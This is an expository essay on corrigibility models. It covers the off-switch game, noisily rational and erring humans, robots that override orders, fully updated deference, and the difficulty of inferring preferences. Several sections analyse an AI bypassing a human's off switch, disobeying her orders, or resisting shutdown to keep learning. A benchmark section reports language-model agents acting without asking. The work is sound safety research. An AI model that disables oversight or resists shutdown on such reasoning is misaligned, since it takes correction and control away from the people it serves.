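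In Russell's hotel example, as Neth presents it, Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. The expected utility of booking at once is the midpoint, 10. There is a 60% chance the booking is good for her, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance it is bad, with an average loss of 20. So G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Waiting is worth 18, and Δ is 8, the expected loss that Alice prevents by rejecting bad bookings.

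In the paperclip game, only the average of the robot's belief mattered, because the robot couldn't learn anything more. In the off-switch game, the spread matters too. If Rob were certain that the booking was worth exactly 10, it would gain nothing from asking, so Δ would be zero.

Rob does better by asking even when it has little doubt about what Alice wants. Neth considers a Rob that is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, with a belief spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, a difference of only 0.5. The game assumes that asking has no downside. If asking interrupted Alice's meeting or risked losing the room, and the expected loss was more than 0.5, Rob would book without asking.

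Waiting for Alice's decision can also lead Rob to act when it otherwise wouldn't. If Rob believed that the booking's utility was equally likely to be anywhere from −60 to 40, booking would have an expected utility of −10, and Rob would do nothing if it couldn't ask her. But there would be a 40% chance that Alice wanted the room, with an average utility of 20 in that case, so proposing it would have an expected utility of 8. Rob would therefore propose the hotel even though it expected her to reject it.

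Within the model, the robot has no reason to influence the human's reply either. A rational human already chooses the better of U and zero, so the robot can only lose by distracting her when she would have pressed the switch or by alarming her when she would not. This is an advantage over a reward for shutting down, which removes both incentives only if it is neither too low nor too high, and which has to be set more precisely as distracting or alarming her gets easier. The advantage depends on her preferences staying fixed. Neth notes that an assistant might have an incentive to change them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

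### Lightning and the off switch

The proof depends on who operates the switch. Suppose that a random event, such as lightning, may switch off a waiting robot, so that the act goes ahead with probability p whatever its value. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which lies between zero and E[U], so it cannot be better than both switching off (worth zero) and acting at once (worth E[U]). Waiting matches the better of these options only if E[U] is zero or the random event always produces the outcome that the robot would have chosen.

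In the hotel example, Alice allows the booking in 60% of cases. If a random switch also allowed it in 60% of cases, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Rob would get by booking at once. When Alice decides, waiting is worth 18. Alice and the random switch block the booking equally often, so the difference of 12 comes entirely from which bookings go ahead.

Statisticians call this difference the covariance of π(U) and U. It is positive if the human tends to allow acts that are better for her. For any belief and any human policy,

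E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

In this case, 18 = 0.6 × 10 + 12. With a switch that worked at random, Rob would lose an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 compared with booking at once, so Δ is 12 − 4 = 8. In general, the robot has an incentive to wait only if the covariance is greater than the average loss from the same number of random interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a version of this condition for bell-shaped beliefs and use it to study humans who make mistakes.

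The machine that Soares and colleagues made indifferent to its shutdown button would shut down whether a programmer or a bolt of lightning pressed the button. The robot in the off-switch game would bypass a switch that it believed to be random if it expected its action to be good. Its deference is therefore more sensitive to human reasons, but it gives a weaker guarantee to an operator who wants the machine to stop whenever the switch is pressed, for whatever reason.

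### Testing the game with Nozick's conditionals

The covariance condition is the part of the game closest to the philosophical requirement of tracking. When a robot waits for a rational human, its behaviour depends on what is good for her because her reply does. But covariance is an average over the robot's belief, whereas tracking concerns what would happen if her reasons were different, which Nozick's two conditionals test directly.

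Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, uses an example to show why both conditionals are necessary. Psychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank to make him believe that he is in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not hold it if he were outside the tank. But he does not know where he is, because the psychologists could just as easily have made him believe something else while he was in the tank. His belief therefore fails the conditional that if the statement were true, he would believe it.

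Nozick also applied tracking to actions, and *Meeting 7* (2019), a handout for a Harvard course on his work, explains the small change he made to do so. The person would not do the act if it were not permitted, and would do it if it were mandatory. This allows for ties, so someone who gives to one of two equally good charities could have given to the other without failing to track what is right. In the off-switch game, an act with negative U corresponds to a forbidden act, and one with positive U to a mandatory act. If U is exactly zero, either choice is acceptable.

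The hotel example gives these results:

| Arrangement | If the hotel were bad for Alice | If it were good for her | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob books at once | Rob books | Rob books | 10 |
| Rob switches itself off | No booking | No booking | 0 |
| Rob waits, switch is random | 60% chance of booking | 60% chance of booking | 6 |
| Rob waits, Alice decides | No booking | Rob books | 18 |

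Only the last arrangement satisfies both conditionals. A Rob that always switches itself off satisfies the conditional about bad hotels but, like the man in the tank, fails the other. With a random switch, Rob could make the right booking only by luck. The last arrangement also resembles the thermometer that ignores humidity, because a rational Alice's reply depends only on how good the booking is for her.

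A rational human's reply tracks U by definition, and a robot that has waited simply does what she decides, so one might object that the game assumes the tracking it seems to produce. But the theorem also gives circumstances in which a robot that could bypass her would choose not to, and so would keep the connection between human reasons and machine behaviour that the tracking condition requires. It does not matter that most of the tracking comes from Alice, because accounts of meaningful human control treat people and machines as parts of one system.

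A more serious gap is that Rob's decision whether to wait depends on its beliefs about Alice. If it wrongly thought she answered at random, it would book without asking, even if all her answers would have been right. Nozick's conditionals are about what would actually happen, so the arrangement satisfies them only if Rob's model of her is accurate enough to make it wait.

### What a yes or no leaves out

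Rob learns from Alice's reply only whether U is above or below zero. If she approves, Rob's belief narrows to the range from 0 to 60, with an average of 30. If she rejects the booking, it narrows to the range from −40 to 0, with an average of −20. After a rejection, Rob cannot tell whether she mildly dislikes the hotel or hates it. It also cannot tell whether the room is too expensive, in which case it should look for a cheaper one, or whether her sister has offered her a bed, in which case it should stop looking. In this game, Rob therefore tracks Alice's overall verdict on one proposal, but not the separate reasons behind it. Rob learns little about the alternatives even when she approves, because she would accept a hotel worth 5 to her if the only other option was no booking. A hotel that Rob did not propose might be worth 50.

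In later models, the human can tell the robot more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has her send the robot a message and shows that she has no incentive to lie. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the message contains her preferences over the possible acts as well as whether she wants the robot to shut down. With this information, the robot could find a better act after she rejects one, though it would still receive her ranking without the reasons for it.

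The off switch is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. For example, if Rob could learn the exact value of U from Alice's messages, it could book only when the hotel was good for her. Its expected utility would be 18, the same as if it had asked, so it would no longer have a positive incentive to leave the decision to her. If the messages also helped it choose among several hotels, it could do better by reading them than by proposing one hotel and waiting.

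Finally, the game ends after one decision, so it doesn't capture the difference between an assistant that learns from a rejection and one that proposes the same hotel again next week. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to a sequence of situations, and the off-switch game is the special case that ends after one move. But in that model the AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, not from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. Whether it asks at the right moments therefore depends on whether those rewards reflect the human's reasons.

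## The off-switch game with an overconfident robot or an erring human

The proof that waiting is never worse assumes that the human allows every good act and stops every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the human can't be relied on to do this. A self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler probably wouldn't understand a problem with its driving, let alone respond sensibly. It would therefore be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. This argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it does not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

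Whether a robot should wait for the human's decision depends on how unsure it is about its action and how well the human judges actions. If the robot is more confident than its evidence justifies, it can act without consulting a human whose judgement would have helped.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the erring human as noisily rational. She usually picks the better option and errs more often when less is at stake. The probability that she allows an act of value U is

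π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches zero, she becomes rational. As β grows without limit, π approaches one half for every act, and her reply carries no more information than a coin toss.

Suppose that a booking is worth either 3 or −1 to Alice and that Rob considers the two equally likely. Booking at once then has an expected utility of 1. The value of waiting depends on Alice:

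| Alice | Allows a good booking | Allows a bad booking | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 95% | 27% | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| β = 4 | 68% | 44% | 0.80 | −0.20 |

At β = 4, Alice still stops more than half of the bad bookings, which saves an average of 0.5 × 0.56 × 1 = 0.28. But she also stops about a third of the good ones, which loses an average of 0.5 × 0.32 × 3 = 0.48, so Rob does better by booking without asking. His incentive to defer turns negative when β rises above about 2.2.

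The size of the stakes matters as much as β. If the booking were worth 30 or −10 and β were still 4, Alice would stop 92% of the bad bookings and almost none of the good ones, and Δ would be about 4.6. In this model, a person too careless to consult about a hotel room becomes a reliable judge when the decision is important enough. This is plausible for an adult who pays more attention to bigger decisions, but it does not fit the toddler, who would understand a serious fault in the car no better than a trivial one. If the human errs at a fixed rate instead, as in Neth's version of the game, higher stakes do not make the human more reliable.

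### The condition for a bell-shaped belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The derivation has three steps:

1. For a Gaussian belief, E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′], where π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to allow an act when it gets slightly better. This is a standard identity, which follows from integration by parts.
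2. Subtract the value of the robot's best option without asking. If μ is at least zero, that option is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the option is to switch off, which is worth zero, so Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π].
3. Let C be the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If the robot would have acted, she overrides it by switching it off, with probability 1 − E[π]. If the robot would have switched itself off, she overrides it by allowing the act, with probability E[π].

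Both cases therefore give

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

This is the covariance condition from the lightning example, worked out for a Gaussian belief. The first term, the covariance of π(U) and U, is the gain from her judgement. The second is the expected loss from the same number of random overrides. If the average slope is negative, which means the human tends to prefer worse acts, waiting is never best.

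For a noisily rational human, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. It is small if β is large, because her decisions then depend little on the act's value. It is also small if she is almost sure to give the same reply whatever the robot proposes, because the robot then learns little by asking.

The hotel example has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. A Gaussian belief with the same mean and variance gives similar results:

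| Alice | Gain from her judgement | Loss from random overrides | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| β = 4 | 0.23 | 0.44 | −0.21 |

A robot that is certain of U has a variance of zero, so only the loss remains. If U is positive, Δ is −U(1 − π), the value of a good act multiplied by the chance that the human wrongly stops it. If U is negative, Δ is Uπ, the value of a bad act multiplied by the chance that she wrongly allows it. (The preprint of the paper has the conditions for these two cases reversed.) Δ is never positive, and it is zero only if the human never errs. A robot that is certain of U therefore has no positive incentive to defer to anyone, and it has a reason to bypass anyone who sometimes makes mistakes.

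### When the robot is too sure

Suppose the booking is still equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, but Rob wrongly assigns a probability of 99% to 3. Rob expects 2.96 from booking at once. If Alice is rational, Rob expects 2.97 from waiting, so Δ has fallen from 0.50 to 0.01. Rob still asks, and Alice still stops every bad booking. Overconfidence alone shrinks Δ toward zero but cannot make it negative, so it does no harm here as long as Rob gives some probability to the booking being bad.

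With so small an incentive, however, even a slight burden on Alice can stop Rob from asking. If answering took time and attention worth more than 0.01 to her, Rob would book without asking, even though asking is really worth 0.50 to her before subtracting that burden. Human error has the same effect. If β is 1, Rob expects only 2.83 from waiting, so it books at once, although at the true odds waiting would have been worth 0.29 more than booking. With this β, Rob stops asking once its probability for a good booking passes about 84%.

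The mistaken belief makes the booking look both better on average and more certain, but a narrower spread alone is enough to lower Δ. In the Gaussian version, suppose that Rob keeps the correct mean of 1 but believes that the standard deviation is 0.5 when it should be 2. Δ then falls from 0.40 to about 0.004 with a rational Alice, and from 0.21 to −0.23 at β = 1.

An overconfident robot also misinterprets the human's objections. Suppose Alice has a β of 1 and rejects the booking. Given the true odds, her rejection makes it 94% likely that the booking is bad for her. Rob starts from 1%, so it reaches only 13% and attributes the rejection to a mistake by Alice. If Rob could still choose, it would book the room anyway, at an expected utility of about 2.5. Rob is somewhat receptive to her reasons, because its belief moves in the right direction, but its action would stay the same.

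If the probability of a good booking really were 99%, the same reasoning would be correct, and asking Alice would leave her 0.13 worse off on average. The fault is in Rob's belief, not its decision rule, so Rob cannot find it by checking its calculation of Δ. Rob needs calibrated beliefs, meaning that things it gives a 99% probability should happen about 99% of the time.

Ordinary engineering choices can unintentionally make a robot overconfident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. One version of the robot kept only its best estimate of the function, as a standard neural network would, and it never deferred. Three other versions tracked their uncertainty with approximations of varying quality. All three sometimes deferred,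 and the differences between them were fairly small, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was far better than keeping only the best estimate.

### The cost of a question

In the original game, asking has no downside. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that each proposal takes a person's time and effort while the robot waits. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would probably never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. If the game accounts for the time and effort that questions take, the best robot sometimes acts without asking, although it may still shut off when someone tells it to.

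It is hard to reduce both the number of questions a robot asks and the risk that the human answers wrongly. People judge long, complicated plans less well than single steps, so a robot that proposes a whole plan has more reason to discount the reply. Freedman and Gleave suggest letting people judge one small step at a time, which makes errors less likely but requires more questions. A commenter on their post doubted that people can always judge small steps safely. For example, a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what the whole message would do.

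Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, calculates how likely an objection must be before a robot should ask. In one example, a warehouse robot's proposed grasp would cause an expected loss of 840 to one type of operator. Asking causes a loss of 100, and the operator can then stop the robot without further loss. If she treats the question as a warning, asking is worthwhile only if the probability that she is this type exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. A robot that correctly put this probability at 50% would ask, but one that wrongly put it at 10% would not. The threshold falls as the possible harm grows, so a well-calibrated robot would ask about dangerous acts even when an objection was unlikely.

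### Why not make the robot very uncertain?

Since uncertainty encourages deference, a designer might program the robot to be less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a designer builds a robot for a customer whose preferences are unknown but come from a known population. The robot receives a noisy signal of what this customer wants. The designer can make the robot treat the signal as noisier than it is, so the robot remains less certain about the customer's preferences.

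The robot's incentive to defer grew steadily with the spread. But its average value to the customer was highest when the spread was exactly what the evidence supported, and declined when the designer widened it further. The decline was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The customer can only reject a bad proposal, not improve it. If Rob ignores most of what it has learned about Alice and picks one of fifty hotels to propose, she can reject it, but she will be no better off than before.

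Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The two faults need not be equally harmful. In the hotel example with β = 1, Alice loses 0.29 if the true odds are even and Rob believes they are 99 to 1. She loses 0.13 if the true odds are 99 to 1 and Rob believes they are even. These figures depend on the payoffs, but a designer who expected some error in either direction could compare such losses to decide whether to make the robot more or less confident. If the act could do severe and irreversible harm, there would be a strong case for making the robot too uncertain rather than too confident.

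### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

The Gaussian belief and the formula for π are convenient but restrictive. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to generalize both. They also wanted to use standard game theory, which assumes that every player is rational, so they represent an erring human as a random choice between two rational players, one who maximizes her utility and one who minimizes it. If Alice would allow a bad booking 27% of the time, Rob has a 27% chance of meeting the minimizer.

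This is a Bayesian game, in which chance decides facts that some players cannot see. Here it settles the value of the act and then the type of human, and the robot moves without knowing either. According to Wängberg and colleagues, the robot needs only five numbers to choose its best move:

- the probability that the act is good;
- its average value if it is good;
- its average value if it is bad;
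- the probability that the human decides correctly if it is good;
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

The value of waiting is the expected gain from the good acts she allows minus the expected loss from the bad acts she allows. With β = 1, the hotel example gives 0.5 × 0.953 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.269 × 1 = 1.29, as before.

The formula is less general than Wängberg and colleagues say. They say it works for any belief and any pattern of errors, but it multiplies the average value of good acts by the average chance that she allows them, and does the same for bad acts. This is correct in the hotel example because that example has only one good value and one bad value. With a range of values, it is generally wrong if she judges important acts more accurately than trivial ones, as a noisily rational human does. For the Gaussian belief with β = 1, the five numbers give a Δ of about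 0.04, but the correct figure is 0.21. A robot that relied on them would bypass such a human too readily, because it would ignore that most of her mistakes are about acts that matter little.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* raises a different objection, that it is counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility. With only two options, this is mainly a matter of interpretation, because choosing the worse one looks the same whether she did it on purpose or by mistake, and the robot's calculation is also the same. With three or more options, the behavior can differ, because a person who makes a mistake will often choose the second best, whereas a minimizer always chooses the worst.

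The signalling model instead adds random noise to the human's estimate of each option, so she confuses options of similar value. It confirms that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to such a human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds a case in which she only appears to err. If she must choose between two options she cannot compare, such as a quiet room and a short walk to her meeting, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will mistake the reversal for an error and become less willing to defer to her.

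### What a fallible operator can control

Once the robot has decided to wait, it does whatever the human decides, even when she is wrong. Her errors matter earlier, when the robot decides whether to give her a choice. As β rises in the hotel example, she keeps full control of the decision until β reaches about 2.2. Δ then becomes negative and Rob begins to book without asking, so even her good decisions no longer have any effect.

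The arrangement with the higher expected utility can therefore differ from the one that better tracks Alice's reasons. When β is 4, Rob gains 0.20 by booking at once. If it waited, it would make the booking 68% of the time when the booking was good for Alice and 44% of the time when it was bad, so its behaviour would depend at least loosely on what was good for her. Booking at once does better on average because good bookings benefit Alice more than bad ones harm her, but Rob then books in both cases and doesn't respond to her reasons at all.

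In the toddler's case, bypassing the switch seems right even to someone who cares about human control. The car can still respond to the reasons of the parents, who want the child to reach school safely, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows a system to track people other than the passenger. But the off-switch game would treat an adult passenger with poor judgement the same way. If she told the car to stop for a foolish reason, the model would include only the loss from stopping. It has no term for her right to decide, which most people would say she has and the toddler lacks. A designer who wanted the car to respect that right would have to add it to the utility function or as a rule that overrides the calculation.

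Current AI agents also have to decide when to ask, although there is no reason to think they calculate Δ. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. In cases where at least two of three human annotators would have asked or otherwise held back, the models chose to act between 20% and 59% of the time. The annotators often disagreed, so these figures are only a rough measure of error.

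The benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature, such as whether a deletion can be undone, which makes them close to a direct test of tracking. Depending on the model, the rate of acting moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of the pairs. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine pairs. The model that agreed most with the annotators did not change its rate of acting in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes. Many of the pairs on stakes and reversibility accidentally changed something else, so the results for single features are less reliable than the overall pattern.

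Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the models with tools had to choose their own actions. Even so, the gap suggests that a model can recognize a reason to ask and fail to act on it, which is a failure of reactivity. Three of the models were also tested with a written policy that determined the right decision, and they followed it almost perfectly. An operator who wants to be consulted before certain acts may therefore do better to name them in an explicit rule than to rely on the agent's sense of when it is unsure.

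## A robot that takes orders and learns preferences from them

In the off-switch game, a robot that bypasses the human acts before she responds to its plan. Many machines instead get an instruction first and could then depart from it. "Do What I Mean" software did this in a small way as early as 1970, when it corrected programmers' mistakes by guessing what they had intended. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models when a robot serves a person better by disobeying her.

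### The supervision game

In each round of the game, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different one. As in CIRL, both receive the same reward, which depends on fixed preferences, θ, that only the human knows. θ is a set of weights, and the value of an action is the weighted sum of its features. If the action is booking a hotel room, the features might be the room's size, price and distance from a meeting. The robot has to infer the weights from the human's orders. She is noisily rational, meaning that the probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β). The robot's actions don't affect later rounds, so it has no reason to experiment.

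Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows the current order, and its autonomy advantage, which is its expected reward minus that of a robot that always obeys. The autonomy advantage can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys.

In an example with invented numbers, Alice orders either a quiet hotel or a central one on every trip. One of them is always worth 2 more to her than the other, and Rob starts out considering both equally likely to be the better one. If β is 2, she orders the better hotel 73% of the time, and each order multiplies the odds that she prefers the hotel she ordered by about 2.7. Rob follows her first order because it has no other evidence. But if she orders the quiet hotel on three trips and the central one on the fourth, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that she prefers the quiet one, so Rob books it against her order.

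After many trips, Rob is almost certain which hotel she prefers and books it every time. It then follows only the 73% of her orders that are right, so its autonomy advantage is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 per trip.

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The best possible robot averages θ over its current beliefs and takes the action that is best for that average. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, because obeying is always one of its options. It is fully obedient if and only if the human is rational:

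- If she is rational, her orders rule out every θ for which any of them would be a mistake. The current order is therefore best for every θ that remains, and also for their average.
- If she sometimes errs, and the robot's prior includes her true θ, the robot eventually learns θ well enough to recognise her mistakes and stops following them.

If Rob estimates θ with a method that takes less computation, his obedience still falls to the rate at which Alice's orders are optimal, and his autonomy advantage still rises to its maximum, provided that the estimate converges to the true value. A robot eventually gains more from autonomy when the human makes more errors, but it also takes longer to learn from her. With a β of 4, Alice would be right only 62% of the time and Rob would eventually gain 0.76 per trip, but each order would multiply the odds by only 1.6.

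### Missing and extra features

These results assume the robot has the right list of features. Milli and colleagues tested wrong lists in simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2. Their robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable and ignoring any prior.

With the right list of features, the robot did better than an obedient one, and its obedience fell as it learned. When some features were missing, it disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than an obedient robot. When irrelevant features were added, it obeyed more than with the right list, but it still reached the maximum autonomy advantage because it eventually learned that those features did not matter.

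The two faults have opposite effects because the robot has to attribute each order either to a preference or to a mistake. With fewer features, it has fewer preferences that could explain an order, so more orders look like mistakes.

In the most extreme case, no preference could justify an order. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). With weights θ₁ and θ₂ on the two features, the actions are worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. One of the outer actions is better than the middle one unless the weights sum to zero, in which case all three tie. A robot that acts on its estimate of the weights therefore never has a reason to prefer the middle action, even if the human orders it.

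Suppose the features are a room's size and its closeness to Alice's meeting, and the choices are a small room far away, a medium one, and a large one nearby. Alice orders the medium room because the large one costs more than her employer will refund. Rob has no feature for the employer's limit. If it starts with a bell-shaped belief about her preferences that leans even slightly toward large, nearby rooms, it will book the large room however often she orders the medium one. In Rob's model, someone who likes large, nearby rooms is just as likely to order the medium room as someone who dislikes them equally strongly, so her orders never reverse the lean.

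A third feature, equal to 1 for a room over the limit and 0 otherwise, would solve the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −5, the rooms are worth −2, 0 and −3, so the medium one is best. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. This is good advice, but it works only if the longer list happens to include the reason that matters.

### A wrong guess about the human's errors

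The maximum-likelihood robot is less affected by a wrong value of β. The probability of each order depends only on θ/β, so if the robot assumes a β twice as large as the true one, it estimates weights θ that are also twice as large. Doubling all the weights does not change which action is best, so the robot acts exactly as it would have with the right β.

The robot that would perform best with a correct model lacks this protection, because its prior fixes the size of the weights. Suppose Rob initially thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice values the quiet hotel 2 units more than the central one, and a 10% chance of the reverse. She orders the central one. If β is 0.5, the probability that she prefers it rises to 86% and Rob obeys. If Rob wrongly assumes that β is 1, the probability rises only to 45% and Rob overrides her. The maximum-likelihood robot would obey in both cases.

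Milli and colleagues also prove that the maximum-likelihood robot obeys a first order whenever some set of weights could justify it, as long as the robot's limit on the size of the weights is high enough. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to a first order. They therefore see a reason to use this method even when the theoretically better one is feasible.

### A trial period of ten orders

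The robot can use the same property to test whether its list of features is complete. In Milli and colleagues' version, it obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the action it was ordered to take. With a complete list it nearly always would, so if the two actions often differ, the list is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, a robot with this test earned more than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

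The test works best when the robot is missing many features. A robot with only one feature could justify just two of ten actions, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least, so most orders would reveal the fault. But with ten actions and nine features, some set of weights almost always makes any given action the best, so a robot that lacked only one of the ten features would pass. It might do well on average and still override Alice in the few cases where the missing feature determines which action is best. Ryan Carey later constructed another case in which the trial period fails to protect the human.

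### Fully updated deference

In the supervision game, the robot becomes less obedient over time because it learns less from each successive order. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues more generally that uncertainty about human preferences makes a machine defer only as long as it still has something to learn from people. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

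*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument and quotes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Suppose a machine considers three accounts of what people want and finds them equally likely. By its own estimate, acting on one of them now would be worth 10 if the guess were right and nothing otherwise, or 3.3 on average. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own aims would be worth 6. So far, this favours shutdown. But the machine could also resist shutdown, find out which account is right, and then act on it. If the delay reduced the value from 10 to 9, this would be its best option. (The numbers are invented.)

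People benefit from this if one of the three accounts is correct. If all three are wrong, the value of 9 exists only in the machine's estimate, and the people who could see the error can no longer correct it. In the essay's example, the machine is certain that people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour and then no longer needs them. Soares and colleagues' machine that would drug people to satisfy them has the same fault.

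Russell replies that such a machine could only result from a bad prior, one that gave zero probability to everything except paperclips. A machine that started with a weak prior and learned gradually would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also applies the off-switch game to a machine that plans to resist shutdown so that it can learn more. Continuing to observe is an action that people might object to, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is already certain how they would decide, it should propose continuing and let them refuse.

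Yudkowsky answers that a machine will stop asking once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of gathering it, even if it is still uncertain. It will then choose the action that does best on average across the remaining possibilities. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from what they value, and that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that did the right thing without letting anyone correct it.

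The off-switch theorem supports Russell's reply only while the robot expects to learn something from the human's decision and trusts her to decide well. That may stop being true once the robot has learned a great deal. The disagreement then depends on whether the robot's model could be wrong in a way that evidence will not correct. Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. If the machine's final goal gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be better off than without its help. But this assumes that a small error in the machine's model causes only a small loss.

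According to *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book, Russell partly answers the problem by requiring that the machine consider the true preferences among the possibilities and be able to add features it did not know about. The reviewer is still unsure what would keep a correctly specified machine open to correction after it has learned everything, but suggests that this might be acceptable. It would be acceptable if people had some way to know that the specification was correct.

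### Preferences and mistakes look alike

More evidence might not reveal that a model is wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

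They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner. If Alice always orders quiet hotels, for example, then she may:

- like quiet hotels and choose well;
- hate quiet hotels and always choose what she likes least;
- have no preferences at all and order quiet hotels out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same orders, so Rob could not tell them apart even by watching her in every possible situation. This ambiguity is worse than the usual kind in inferring preferences from rational behaviour, which an observer can mostly resolve by watching the person in enough different environments.

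Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit the data equally well, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so a sensible account of Alice and its opposite are about equally simple. Explanations like the habit one are among the simplest. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is considerably more complex than these, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

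The noisily rational model has the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both θ and β does not change the ratio θ/β or the probability of any order. The maximum-likelihood robot can choose the right actions even if it has the size of β completely wrong. With the wrong sign, however, it would choose the worst actions, and no order could reveal the mistake. Its designers therefore have to assume that β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what is better for them.

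Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour and no observation can establish it. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. Asking Alice what she wants does not remove the need for them, because her answer is also behaviour, and Rob has to assume that she usually means what she says. Still, the assumption that people mostly choose and speak in their own interest is very plausible, and it rules out the most absurd explanations of their behaviour. It is harder to describe human errors accurately enough to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

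### How small errors become large ones

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. For example, most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that they discount the near future more steeply. Such errors matter more for a program that has to find out what people want than for one that only has to imitate them.

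A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that an arbitrarily small mistake about a person's discount factor can lead a robot to infer preferences that are nearly unrelated to her real ones. This can happen because some gains and losses cancel out at the discount factor the robot assumes. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.95 per step and Rob assumes 0.96. At 0.96, a gain of 960 followed one step later by a loss of 1,000 is worth nothing, so Rob can add this pair to its estimate of her reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. At 0.95, the pair is worth 960 − 950 = 10, and a pair ten times as large would be worth 100. Rob's estimate can therefore fit Alice's behaviour perfectly and still consist mostly of values she does not have.

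Skalse and Abate prove the same for small mistakes about how actions affect the world. But a wrong β does no harm, which agrees with Milli and colleagues' result. The simplified supervision game avoids the other two problems only because its rounds are independent, so neither the future nor the consequences of an action matter in it.

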